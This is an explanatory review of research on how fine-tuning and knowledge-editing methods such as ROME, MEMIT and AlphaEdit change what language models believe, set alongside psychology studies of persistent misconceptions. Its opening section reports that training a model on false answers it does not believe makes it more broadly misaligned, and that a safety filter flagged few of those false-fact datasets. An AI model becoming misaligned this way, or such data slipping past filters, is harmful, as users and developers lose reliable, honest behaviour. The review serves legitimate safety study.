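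The main experiments used Qwen3.6-27B, an open model released in 2026. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy on each level in each subject, and others on correct answers. They left the instruction to be wrong out of the training data, so the copies trained on wrong answers were given only ordinary questions with confident wrong answers. They then asked the copies two sets of unrelated questions designed to reveal misalignment. In arithmetic, misaligned answers rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme. General knowledge barely declined, so the training probably hadn't simply broken the model.

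To measure belief, they gave the model multiple-choice questions with the true answer and one wrong answer from each level, and recorded the probability it gave to each option. They rotated the options so that a preference for a particular letter couldn't affect the result. They also measured belief with a linear probe. In all four subjects, the less the model believed the answers before training on them, the more misaligned it became. The correlations were stronger than 0.8 on one set of questions and 0.7 on the other.

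After training, the measures of belief disagreed. The models' free-form answers were about as wrong as the ones they had trained on, but in multiple choice the models still favored the true answers. The probe became less able to separate true answers from wrong ones of the kind the model had learned. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this disagreement internal inconsistency and suspect that it causes the misalignment.

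Other explanations are possible. Absurd answers are harder to believe, but they also read more like the work of someone who is lying or joking, and the model may have learned from the text to imitate that kind of person. The multiple-choice result may also be partly due to the format, because the models were trained to write out wrong answers but never to pick a letter.

### How much of the true belief survives

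In the second half of the study, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught each copy of the model a single false fact, which is closer to what developers do when they update a model. They chose 12 facts that the original model clearly believed, such as that the United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union in 2016, and trained copies to say the opposite. The training answers covered questions ranging from the referendum itself to planning a weekend in Paris from London. Every copy learned to assert its false fact.

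What differed was how much of the old belief remained. The researchers ran true and false statements about each fact through the trained model, and the probe gave each statement a score s, with higher scores for statements that the model seemed to represent as true. They defined the surviving belief in the true fact as

$$\text{surviving belief} = \frac{\text{mean}(s_{\text{true}}) - \text{mean}(s_{\text{false}})}{\text{standard deviation of } s \text{ on unrelated statements}}$$

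A large positive value means that the model still represents the true version as true, regardless of its output. Zero means that it represents the two versions as equally true, and a negative value means that it represents the false version as more true than the true one.

Models that kept more of their original belief after training were more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on the first set of questions and 0.77 on the second. These correlations rest on only about a dozen facts. One model, trained on a false fact about Pluto, was more misaligned than the pattern predicts.

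The results from the two halves of the study are also harder to reconcile than they seem. With graded answers, misalignment was worst where the probe had most trouble telling true from false, but with single facts, it was worst where the probe told them apart most clearly. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues see internal inconsistency in both cases, but their evidence that the model retains the truth comes from its multiple-choice answers in the first half and from the probe scores in the second. A single measure that predicted misalignment in both halves would be more convincing.

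### An instruction or a story

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught each false fact in two ways. In the first, they told a model to write incorrect training answers based on the false claim and never to admit that it was false. In the second, they gave the model a description of a world in which, for example, Britain had voted to remain in the EU, including the events that followed, and told it that it knew this to be true. They again removed the instructions before fine-tuning, so the trained model saw only the questions and answers.

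On the first set of misalignment questions, the story version caused less misalignment than the other version for all 12 facts. On the second set, it caused less for 11 facts and tied on the twelfth, which was about mitochondria. The difference was large for the facts about Pluto and the world's largest ocean, but close to zero for several about recent events.

Most models trained on the story version had a surviving belief below zero, so they had largely adopted the false fact. This fits the idea that a model is less misaligned when it believes what it says. But at the same level of surviving belief, misalignment rose more slowly with the story than with the instruction, so belief can't fully explain the difference.

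A developer would have trouble spotting the worse version by reading the data. A safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, but it flagged most of the bad medical advice the researchers used for comparison. A simple word-counting classifier told the two versions apart 89% of the time, but only about 60% on a fact it hadn't seen, where guessing would give 50%.

Slocum and colleagues had found a similar split in what models believe. They trained a model on conversations that each began with an instruction to pretend a false claim was true. When they later asked about the claim without that instruction, the model didn't believe it. Because the instruction was always there in training, the model could learn to give false answers only when told to. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' models, however, never saw such an instruction and gave the false answers to everyone.

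### The student who writes what the examiner wants

A student who believes in the upward force on the coin may write "only gravity acts" in an exam to get the marks. The models trained under the instruction look similar, since they give the required answer while something inside them still favours the old one. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found a similar gap between what models answer and how they act. After training on false documents, eight models gave the false answer at least 95.8% of the time when asked directly about the false claims. In a card game where the choice depended on the same facts, the training increased choices that fit the false claims by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points, compared with training on truthful documents.

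The comparison with the student fails in several ways. The student knows that an exam is going on and can say something else to a friend afterwards, while the fine-tuned model has no separate setting to confine the answer to. Writing what the examiner wants about coins also doesn't make a student less honest about cooking, whereas fine-tuning adjusts weights that the model uses for everything, which may be why training on one fact can affect its answers on others. Despite the paper's title, a probe score is weak evidence that a model is knowingly saying something false.

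A more important difference for correcting misconceptions is that the examiner wants the true answer and the student believes a false one, whereas in these experiments the model was right to begin with and the training was wrong. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues argue that a model can't distinguish true updates from false ones when they contradict what it knows. If so, a developer who trains a model to recite a true correction that it doesn't believe would run the same risk, and should check what the model believes as well as what it says.

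That is an inference, because the experiments never corrected a real misconception. The models trained on true facts stayed at the normal rate of misaligned answers, but they already believed those facts. A true correction may also be easier to believe than a false one, since the model's other knowledge should support it. Researchers could test this by finding misconceptions that a model firmly holds and training it on the truth, both as an instruction and as a coherent account. Finding enough of them could be difficult, because the best models in Koopman and Zuccon's study accepted few common myths.

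## Editing a single fact in a model's weights

Knowledge editing is meant to change a fact without the side effects that fine-tuning can have on other subjects. The editor first finds where the model looks up the fact, then changes only the weights there. Researchers call this approach locate-and-edit, and its three best-known methods are ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They write each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Space Needle", "is located in" and "Seattle". In this example, the edit changes the object to "Paris".

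### Finding where the model looks up the fact

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. The attention part carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the feed-forward part processes each token separately. Meng and colleagues ran the model three times to find out which parts matter for a fact.

1. They gave the model "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations while it predicted "Seattle".
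2. They added random noise to the numbers that represent the words "Space Needle", which usually made the prediction wrong.
3. They repeated the noisy run but restored one of the recorded activations. If "Seattle" became likely again, that activation must have carried information about the answer.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer in GPT-2 XL by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward layers contributed much more at that token than the attention layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model receive a representation of the subject and output facts about it.

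### How ROME changes the fact

Inside a feed-forward layer, the model turns its representation of the token "Needle" into a list of numbers k, called the key. It then multiplies the key by a matrix of weights W to get another list of numbers, the value v = Wk, which it adds to its representation of the token. The matrix therefore works like a store of facts, in which the key for the Space Needle retrieves a value that helps the model output "Seattle".

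ROME needs a key for the subject and a value for the new fact. The key k\* is the average of the keys that the model computes for "Space Needle" after various short random texts. ROME then searches for the value v\*, a list of numbers that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the layer's normal output. The search also penalizes changes to the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower.

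The last step is to find a change Δ to the weights that makes the key retrieve the new value:

$$(W + \Delta)\,k_* = v_* \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Delta k_* = v_* - Wk_*$$

Many different changes would do this. ROME picks the one that least disturbs the values retrieved by other keys kᵢ, which means making the sum of the squared lengths of Δkᵢ as small as possible. Let C be the sum of kᵢkᵢᵀ over those other keys, which the editor estimates from Wikipedia text. The standard method for minimising something under a constraint, Lagrange multipliers, shows that the best Δ has the form Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ for some column of numbers Λ. Putting this into the constraint gives Λ, and so

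$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

Multiplying this by k\* gives v\* − Wk\*, as required. The change is a rank-one matrix, meaning a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row.

The formula also predicts what happens to other subjects. A subject with key k receives the same push towards Paris, scaled by

$$\frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

Suppose keys have only two numbers and C is the identity matrix. If the Space Needle's key is (1, 0) and the key for Pike Place Market, also in Seattle, is (0.6, 0.8), the market receives 60% of the push. A subject with the key (0, 1) receives none.

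### What MEMIT and AlphaEdit add

ROME makes one edit at a time, and its developers meant it as a tool for studying how models store facts. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, found that it worked well for up to 10 edits in a row but was getting worse by 32. Their own method, MEMIT, inserts thousands of facts together:

$$\Delta = R K_1^T\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}$$

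The columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts, and the columns of R are the changes needed in their values. C₀ has the same role as C in ROME, with an added weight that sets how strongly to protect old facts. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that the two methods optimize the same objective. ROME requires the new key to retrieve exactly the new value, whereas MEMIT allows small errors in order to fit all the old and new facts as well as possible.

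MEMIT also spreads the change across several layers. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, it edits layers 3 to 8. Layer 3 makes a sixth of the required change, layer 4 makes a fifth of what remains, and so on. MEMIT recomputes the keys after each layer, because changing one layer alters the next one's input.

AlphaEdit, published by Junfeng Fang and colleagues in 2025, starts from a MEMIT-style update and adds stricter protection. As *HoReN* (2026) explains, it removes any part of the weight change that would act on the keys of a sample of facts to be preserved. If P is the matrix that does this and k₀ is a preserved key, then Pk₀ = 0 and

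$$(W + \Delta P)\,k_0 = Wk_0$$

In the two-number example, suppose Pike Place Market is one of the preserved facts. The editor can then use only (0.64, −0.48), the part of the Space Needle's key at right angles to the market's key. The Space Needle still receives the full push towards Paris and the market no longer receives any, but the weights have to change by 25% more. AlphaEdit is also designed to protect earlier edits from later ones, according to *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026).

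### How researchers score an edit

Most studies report three scores. The examples below follow the rules of CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts that Meng and colleagues compiled to test ROME.

| Score | Example prompt | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The Space Needle is located in the city of | "Paris" is more likely than "Seattle" |
| Paraphrase (or generalisation) | To see the Space Needle, you should travel to | "Paris" is more likely than "Seattle" |
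| Locality (or specificity) | Pike Place Market is located in the city of | "Seattle" is more likely than "Paris" |

On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100% for efficacy, 96% for paraphrase and 75% for locality, compared with 78% for locality in the unedited model. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also scored 100% for efficacy, but only 40% for locality. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 99%, 89% and 74% on the same three measures, while ROME scored about 50% on each, no better than chance.

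ROME could also affect text that didn't repeat the edited sentence. After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. The vaccine claim was false, but the edit had done more than make the model memorise a phrase.

High scores on tests of model editing are easier to get than they seem. The efficacy score on CounterFact compares the probabilities of only two answers, the new one and the original. An edit therefore counts as successful if "Paris" has a probability of 2% and "Seattle" 1%, even if the model would say something else. Some other tests require the new answer to be the most likely one, but they often use teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct beginning of the answer when checking each later token. For example, a model given "Illinois Institute of" will have little trouble predicting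 "Technology".

The paraphrases usually name the same subject as the original prompt, so they activate the key that the editor changed. Because the right response to both the efficacy and the paraphrase prompts is always the new object, a model that output "Paris" for every prompt that mentioned the Space Needle would pass both tests.

*MetaKE* (2026) reports efficacy above 99% for AlphaEdit on CounterFact with three models, and between 93.5% and 99.6% on ZsRE, a set of questions and answers. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), Ren, Song and colleagues instead had Llama 3.1 8B write its own answers to ZsRE questions and used another model to judge their meaning. After AlphaEdit inserted all the facts, the model gave the new answer to 69% of the direct questions and 56% of the reworded ones. The two studies may have used different models and numbers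 of edits, so the difference in scoring may not explain the whole gap.

### Facts that should change with the edit

ROME attaches the new fact to the Space Needle's key, so the edit has no effect until the text mentions the Space Needle. Someone who asks the edited model for a famous tower in Seattle may still be told about the Space Needle. The ROME and MEMIT papers both acknowledge this limit. For instance, changing both "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" requires two edits.

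A question that names the subject may still require an inference. If the Space Needle were in Paris, a visitor would pay for a ticket in euros. But the editor chose the new value to make the model say "Paris" when asked for a city, without testing its answers about currency.

Two test sets made it widely known that edited models often recall a new fact but fail on questions that depend on it. MQuAKE, which Zexuan Zhong and colleagues released in 2023, contains multi-hop questions, whose answers depend on a chain of facts. For example, a model edited to name a new US president should also change its answer when asked who the president's spouse is. RippleEdits, by Cohen and colleagues (2024), tests whether an edit also updates related facts.

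More recent methods still have this weakness. Ren and colleagues use the term portability for success on questions that need the new fact in another form, such as a reversed relation, and AlphaEdit's portability on Llama 3.1 8B was under 9%. They also made single edits to a small version of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, and compared the results with those of a method that puts the new fact in the prompt.

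| Method | Direct questions | Portability questions |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3% | 4% |
| ROME | 36% | 18% |
| AlphaEdit | 43% | 9% |
| New fact supplied in the prompt | 85% | 42% |

Even when the model had the new fact in its prompt, its success rate was roughly half as high on the portability questions as on the direct ones, so some portability questions must be hard in themselves. ROME's score fell by the same proportion, which suggests that its main problem here was inserting the fact at all. AlphaEdit did better than ROME on the direct questions, but its score fell by almost four-fifths on the portability questions.

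*Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) tested a series of AlphaEdit edits on the RippleEdits data. The model gave the new answer to 98% of direct questions but only 48% of the questions that tested generalisation. Its answers to questions unrelated to the edits stayed the same in 29% of cases, even though AlphaEdit has extra protection against such changes.

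Tests of implied facts can be faulty. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues, 2026) used a program to find rules in a database of facts and GPT-4 to write questions based on them. The paper reports a gap of up to 24% between scores on edited facts and scores on the facts that should follow from them. But one of its examples changes the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship to Australian and requires her husband's nationality to change too. A wife's nationality doesn't determine her husband's, though spouses often share one, so a model that left his unchanged would not have made a mistake. The study also used versions of GPT-2 that scored poorly even on the edited facts.

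### The same answer to a statement and its negation

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried a simpler test. One of their edits changed the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. They then prompted the model with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", which it should not complete with "English". They also did the reverse, editing the model with "is not English" and then prompting it without the "not".

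They tested nine methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on four sets of facts and two models, making 2,000 edits in batches of 100. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the new object ("English" in the example) for AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B.

| Set of facts | Edit "is", test "is" | Edit "is", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
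| CounterFact | 96% | 73% | 96% | 83% |
| ZsRE | 94% | 88% | 94% | 87% |
| MQuAKE | 91% | 53% | 90% | 73% |
| WikiCounterFact | 65% | 4% | 64% | 36% |

A model that had learned the meaning of the edited sentence would score low in the second and fourth columns of figures, but the scores were high on the first three sets of facts. Liu and colleagues think editing exploits shortcuts, much as an attacker can fool an image classifier by adding noise that people can't see. On this view, the edit links "Darrieux" to "English" and makes little use of the words between them.

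This is plausible given how the methods work. These models read from left to right, so the key at "Darrieux" is the same whether the next words are "is" or "is not". An unedited model has the same limitation and has to handle the "not" in later processing. But the editing method searched for a value that would produce "English" after one form of the sentence, without testing it after the other.

Liu and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that all nine methods fail completely on all four sets. On WikiCounterFact, the Llama model gave the new object after "is not" only 4% to 8% of the time, depending on the method. They also don't report how often the unedited models completed a negated sentence with their original answer. If an unedited model often says that Darrieux's mother tongue is not French, some of the failure comes from the model's poor handling of negation. Since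 each model received 2,000 edits, the results may also be worse than they would be after one.

In their second test, which avoids negation, they asked the edited models whether statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" were true or false. On CounterFact, Llama 3 edited with AlphaEdit gave the new object 96% of the time when completing sentences but labeled 77% of the new statements true. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 86% and 31%. Liu and colleagues excluded statements that a model labeled true both before and after editing but kept those it labeled true before and false after. The exclusion may have slightly lowered the share labeled true, but it can't explain a gap as large as Qwen's.

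### Models that reason before they answer

A model that reasons in writing has many chances to return to the old fact before it answers. Suppose it has been edited to place the Space Needle in Paris, but begins by writing that the tower was built for the 1962 World's Fair in Seattle. The model then continues from that sentence, which supports the old answer. Ren and colleagues found that the edited DeepSeek model could predict the right next word, but its reasoning often went back to the outdated fact. Sometimes the model kept its reasoning consistent by inventing a plausible explanation.

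Also in June 2026, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CRANE*, studied models that take both images and text. In one example, they showed a model a photograph of the central library of UNAM, a university in Mexico City, with an edit labelling it Brasenose College, Oxford. With teacher forcing, the edit scored almost 100%. When the model wrote freely, it recognised the library in its reasoning and rejected the edit.

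Other edits damaged the reasoning itself. Vision-R1, a model trained to reason in a fixed format before answering, never produced that format correctly after being edited with fine-tuning or LoRA. Huang and colleagues didn't test the locate-and-edit methods ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, so this result doesn't show whether such methods do the same damage.

The clearest rejections were of edits supplied in the prompt. Vision-R1 accepted 57% of these when the picture was compatible with the edit and 11% when it wasn't. LLaVA-1.5, which doesn't reason first, accepted 99.7% and 92%. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning. However, Qwen2.5-VL, which they say has no built-in reasoning, accepted only 24% and 6%, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Rejecting the edit was also sensible, since the photograph actually showed a library in Mexico.

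### The student who has memorised one sentence

A student can memorise "only gravity acts on the coin" for an exam, repeat it in slightly different words, and still draw an extra force arrow on a ball thrown sideways. Similarly, an edited model may give the new answer when asked about the subject directly but not use it to work out anything else. If it writes out its reasoning, it may abandon the new answer, as the student might when asked to explain why the coin keeps rising.

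The negation results show a difference between an edited model and a student who has memorised the sentence. The student would be unlikely to complete "the only force on the coin is not" with "gravity", because the student understands the sentence even without seeing what follows from it. Memorising also leaves the student's other ideas about physics unchanged, but repeated edits can damage a model's other abilities. After 100 edits with ROME, the DeepSeek model's accuracy in mathematics dropped almost to zero.

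Ren and colleagues offer a possible reason for the damage. A model's activations vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. They measure an edit's effect in each direction k relative to the normal variation there:

$$R_k = \frac{|c_k|}{\sigma_k / \sqrt{n}}$$

Here c_k is how far the edit moves the activations in that direction, and σ_k/√n is their typical size there across n samples of text. Where the activations normally vary little, even a small change can be very large relative to their typical size. If a hundred edits all push the same way, the effect is a hundred times larger. With ROME and MEMIT, larger values of R generally went with worse editing scores, but with AlphaEdit the two had no reliable relationship. The theory doesn't show that the directions with little variation matter for the model's answers, and Ren and colleagues present it as a hypothesis for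 others to test.

### When an edit is enough

An advantage of editing is that it is quick. MEMIT took 7.4 hours to make 10,000 edits to GPT-J on a single graphics card, or under three seconds per fact. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports 3.6 hours for the same number on a LLaMA model, using less precise arithmetic. Editing doesn't require writing thousands of training documents, and the edited model runs as fast as the original. Adding a fact to a searchable store of documents is even quicker, but the model has to search the store and read a longer prompt every time someone asks a question.

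The damage is not inevitable. AlphaEdit left the DeepSeek model's performance in mathematics almost unchanged after 100 edits, and Ren and colleagues say that their results are not a reason to reject editing altogether. An edit may be enough for a developer who wants a model to name a company's new chief executive, or for a researcher who wants to see which layers affect an answer. Correcting the idea that a rising coin needs an upward force is a different task, because that idea is about moving objects in general and has no single subject whose key an editor could change.

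## How the old belief survives and returns

A student who used to draw an upward force on a rising coin may stop drawing it after a good course. The student may no longer have the old idea, or may still think of it each time but have learned to overrule it. The diagram looks the same either way, so psychologists have looked at other signs, such as how long people take to answer and which mistakes they make in a hurry. Researchers face a similar question when an edited model stops giving an old answer, but they can also interfere with the model itself to see whether the answer comes back.

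### Slow answers to easy questions

In *Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions*, Shtulman and Valcarcel (2012) asked college students to judge as quickly as they could whether scientific statements were true. According to Scientific American, 150 students judged 200 statements about astronomy, evolution, genetics, physiology, waves and other subjects. Half of the statements have the same answer in science and in everyday thinking. Rocks, for example, are made of matter on either view, and numbers are not. The answers differ for the other half. Air is made of matter, but to a child it seems like nothing.

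The two kinds of statement were closely matched. "The moon revolves around the Earth" and "the Earth revolves around the sun" are both true and have almost the same wording, but only the second contradicts what people seem to see every day.

Students were slower and less accurate when science and everyday ideas disagreed. Many people answering in a hurry say that the Earth does not go round the sun, and those who answer correctly take longer than they do to confirm that the moon goes round the Earth. If learning astronomy had replaced the childhood idea, that idea could not cause a delay. Shtulman and Valcarcel concluded that the naive theory survives and still brings an answer to mind, which the student needs time to reject. *Science fact or fiction*, a news item from Occidental College, where Shtulman works, quotes the paper as saying that scientific knowledge serves to "mask, rather than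 replace" people's first intuitions.

Shtulman and Kelsey Harrington later gave a similar test, covering ten subjects, to 104 adults with an average age of about 20 and 48 with an average age of about 65. The older adults were as accurate as the younger ones. Shtulman and Harrington concluded that naive theories persist for more than four decades after people learn the science that contradicts them. However, they compared different people at one point in time rather than following the same people over those decades.

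### Scientists in a hurry

College students may simply not have learned the science very well, so it helps to test scientists too. In 2013 the psychologists Deborah Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston reported that physical scientists under time pressure accept explanations that give nature a purpose. *The effect of abstract versus concrete framing on judgments* quotes one such explanation: "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe." Trees actually give off oxygen as a by-product of making sugar, and would do so even if there were no animals. The same paper describes a study in which professional biologists under time pressure fell back on the idea that plants are not alive.

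Brain-imaging studies link answers like these to inhibition, or holding back the first response that comes to mind. In *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics*, participants judged naive ideas more slowly and less accurately than matched control statements. Regions at the front of the brain that psychologists associate with inhibition were also more active when they judged the naive ideas. On this reading, even experts still have to hold back the naive answer.

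### What else could slow people down?

People also retrieve a well-practised fact faster than one they rarely use, even when no false belief interferes. The sentence about the moon may be more familiar, or easier to picture. Shtulman and Young, in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, compare "bricks have weight" with "bubbles have weight", which have the same grammar. But people lift bricks and talk about how heavy they are, while hardly anyone mentions the weight of a bubble.

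Ambiguous wording is also a problem. For example, science and intuition are supposed to disagree on the statement "fire is composed of matter". A flame contains hot gas, but fire is also a chemical reaction, so a careful student might hesitate over what the statement means.

The mistakes are less informative than they look, because on a true-or-false question that intuition gets wrong, every mistake agrees with intuition, even when someone just pressed the wrong button. The brain images have a similar weakness, because the front of the brain works harder in many kinds of difficult task. *Neural Mechanisms of Inhibition in Scientific Reasoning* adds that earlier studies pooled true statements that seem false with false statements that seem true. People may reason about these two kinds differently, which could partly explain why the studies gave an unclear picture of inhibition.

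Better evidence comes from tests in which wording matters less. Adults can say at once that a wooden ball is more likely to float than a lead ball of the same size. They take reliably longer when the wooden ball is large and the lead one small, as if they still partly expected big things to sink. Cognition and Culture's *How persistent are intuitive (erroneous) beliefs?* describes an experiment in which people watched a moving object vanish and then recalled where they had last seen it. They usually remembered it as further along than it was, on a path that fits the impetus theory better than Newton's.

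The most persuasive case involves patients with Alzheimer's disease. *How Children's Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding* describes studies of what people count as alive. Undergraduates in a hurry make the same mistakes as preschoolers, calling some moving objects alive and some plants not alive. The patients make these mistakes even when they aren't rushed, and when asked what life is, they define it by movement and not by metabolism. They produced the childhood idea themselves, so a badly worded statement can't be the reason. The disease may have destroyed the biological concept, leaving the patients to rebuild an everyday one from what they saw around them. Still, it would be quite a coincidence if so many different tests brought out the same childhood ideas and none of those ideas had survived. The slow answers alone would not establish that they had.

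### One mask that undoes many edits

A language model runs each token through the same layers whether the question is easy or hard, so researchers can't look for hesitation in the time it takes to produce a word. But they can switch off some of its weights and see which answer it gives without them.

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) used a mask to make the original answers more likely than the new ones in models edited by ROME and MEMIT. A mask specifies which of the edited layer's weights to keep and which to set to zero. The researchers trained one mask on many different edits at once, aiming to remove few weights, and then applied it to edits not used in training. Before they applied the mask, the edited models preferred the original answer in at most 7% of cases.

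| Editing method | Model | Share of the layer's weights removed | Original answer more likely than the new one | Same top prediction as before the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME | Llama 3.2 3B | 10% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 15% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT | Llama 3.2 3B | 9% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 8% | 70% | 60% |

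Anyone who knew the change Δ that an edit made to the weights could bring back the old fact by subtracting Δ. The mask's success is more surprising, because each fact has its own Δ and the mask worked even on facts whose Δ it had never been trained on. Only 18% of the weights it removed in GPT-2 XL were ones that ROME had changed a lot, so it wasn't just deleting the largest changes. Holmov and colleagues conclude that very different edits depend on a common set of weights.

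They also propose that the edits work by diverting the model's attention to the new answer, leaving the stored fact in place. After an edit with ROME, the edited layer in GPT-2 XL contributes about 35 times as much to the answer as it did before. The attention parts of later layers then pass this stronger signal to the end of the sentence, where the model makes its prediction. The feed-forward parts of those layers behave much as they do for the original fact. On this account, the model returns to the old answer because the mask removes the extra attention.

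Two further results fit this account. ROME's success rate on new edits fell from 98% to 38% when the researchers kept the mask on during editing. The mask also partly repaired the damage ROME had done to GPT-2 XL's ability to predict ordinary text. Removing weights would be unlikely to improve the model in this way if the edits had overwritten the old knowledge.

The measure of preference for the original answer compares only two answers, so a model that had lost all knowledge of the fact would still favour the original about half the time by chance. This matters most for a test on ten kinds of fact absent from the mask's training, where the mask reversed 77% of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL but only 59% in Llama. The last column of the table is better evidence, since a model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens and would rarely hit on its earlier prediction by chance. Holmov and colleagues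 don't give that figure for the ten new kinds of fact.

### Recovering old answers with the weights untouched

Because the mask alters the model, a sceptic could argue that it repairs the damage instead of showing what the edited model contains. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) avoid this objection by leaving the edited weights unchanged and placing a learned prefix before the question. The prefix is a short series of vectors that take the place of words but don't correspond to any real ones, and it is the same for every question.

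The researchers trained the prefix on 1,000 edited facts and tested it on 1,000 others, with three models and five editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. In one example, an edited model gives an American football player's position as midfielder, but with the prefix it gives quarterback again. Across all combinations, the model's top prediction with the prefix matched its prediction before the edit for an average of 80% of the held-out facts. Holmov and colleagues' mask scored 73% on the same test. A prefix trained on one method's edits also worked on edits made by the others, with average scores between 74% and 83%.

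Baser and colleagues also looked for a prefix made of ordinary text, which would work without access to the model's inner workings. This approach recovered 49% of the facts.

In the MEMIT-edited models, the learned prefix cut the edit's measured contribution by 64% to 87%. But it fell by about as much for facts the prefix failed to recover, so weakening the edit isn't enough to bring the old answer back. Something else has to supply it, presumably the model's original knowledge of the fact. With the same prefix, the edited and unedited models had almost identical activations by the final layer.

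Both studies are evidence that the edits suppressed the fact, because a mask or a prefix could not recover a fact that had been erased. They don't show that the fact survives undamaged. Baser and colleagues say that recovering the old behaviour does not prove that the old knowledge is intact in any particular place in the model.

### Does the recovery signal supply the answer?

The researchers trained both the mask and the prefix on the original answers, so the model may have learned those answers from this training rather than retained them, just as a student coached with the answer key may not have known the answers beforehand.

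Testing on held-out facts rules out the simplest form of this objection, because a prefix that had only memorised the positions of the players in its training set would be useless for any other player. But the prefix could still have learned something more general. Suppose that most of the people whose mother tongue had been edited in the training set really spoke French. A signal that made "French" more likely whenever a question was about languages would then recover many held-out facts, whether or not the model still knew them. The facts used in these studies make this possible to some extent. In Holmov and colleagues' test of ROME, 1,700 held-out facts shared just 204 original answers and came from the same ten kinds of fact as the training set. Their test on ten new kinds of fact helps to answer the objection, so its weaker result for Llama matters.

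Another experiment by Baser and colleagues makes the prefix's effect harder to interpret. When they put the prefix before questions to unedited models, the share of answers that another language model judged correct rose from 36% to 55%. On a stricter measure, which counts an answer only if it comes at the very start, the share rose from 21% to 51%. The larger gain on the strict measure suggests that the prefix works partly by getting the models to answer straight away instead of rambling. The gain on the lenient measure may mean that the prefix brings out facts stored in the models that ordinary prompts miss, as Baser and colleagues suggest, or that it makes the models better at guessing.

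Either way, the prefix does more than cancel an edit. The unedited GPT-2 XL answered only 22% of the questions correctly, so many of the predictions that came back after an edit were probably wrong to begin with. The 80% is therefore best read as the share of old behaviour that returned, rather than the share of correct facts recovered.

Methods that never use the original answers avoid the objection. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* describes one such method, from another 2026 paper by Paul Youssef and colleagues. A standard calculation splits any matrix of weights into a sum of simple patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest. Youssef and colleagues found that edits lie mostly in the strongest patterns, and that removing those moves the model's output back towards what it was before the edit. Baser and colleagues also cite their own earlier work,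 in which an edited model returned to its old answers when they split the words of the question into different tokens.

These results make it likely that ROME, MEMIT and similar methods mostly suppress facts. A cleaner test would include facts that the original model never knew, such as the birthplace of an invented person. If a mask or prefix also produced the answers the researchers had chosen for those, it would have to be supplying the answers rather than recovering them.

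### When the prompt mentions the old answer

The old answer can also return without further training. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) edited a model to change its answer for who is president of the United States from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The model gave the new answer when asked the question alone, but went back to Biden when the prompt began with "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" They call this superficial editing, and tested it with three kinds of opening text: a question like this one, a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, and the old answer repeated several times.

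With AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B, the old answer returned in 73% of cases after the Wikipedia summary, 68% after the repetition and 35% after the question. With ROME, the figures were 55%, 62% and 38%. These rates are a poor guide to how often edits fail in general, because the researchers edited models with ROME, MEMIT and another method, then built the test from the cases in which an edited model had gone back to its old answer. The rates do show that when one editing method fails on a case, another will often fail on it too.

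Xie and colleagues looked for the source of the old answer in the attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of each layer. A few heads in the later layers were adding the old answer to the model's prediction. Switching these heads off in Llama after ROME edits reduced the old answer's average probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%. The researchers say these heads contain the original knowledge.

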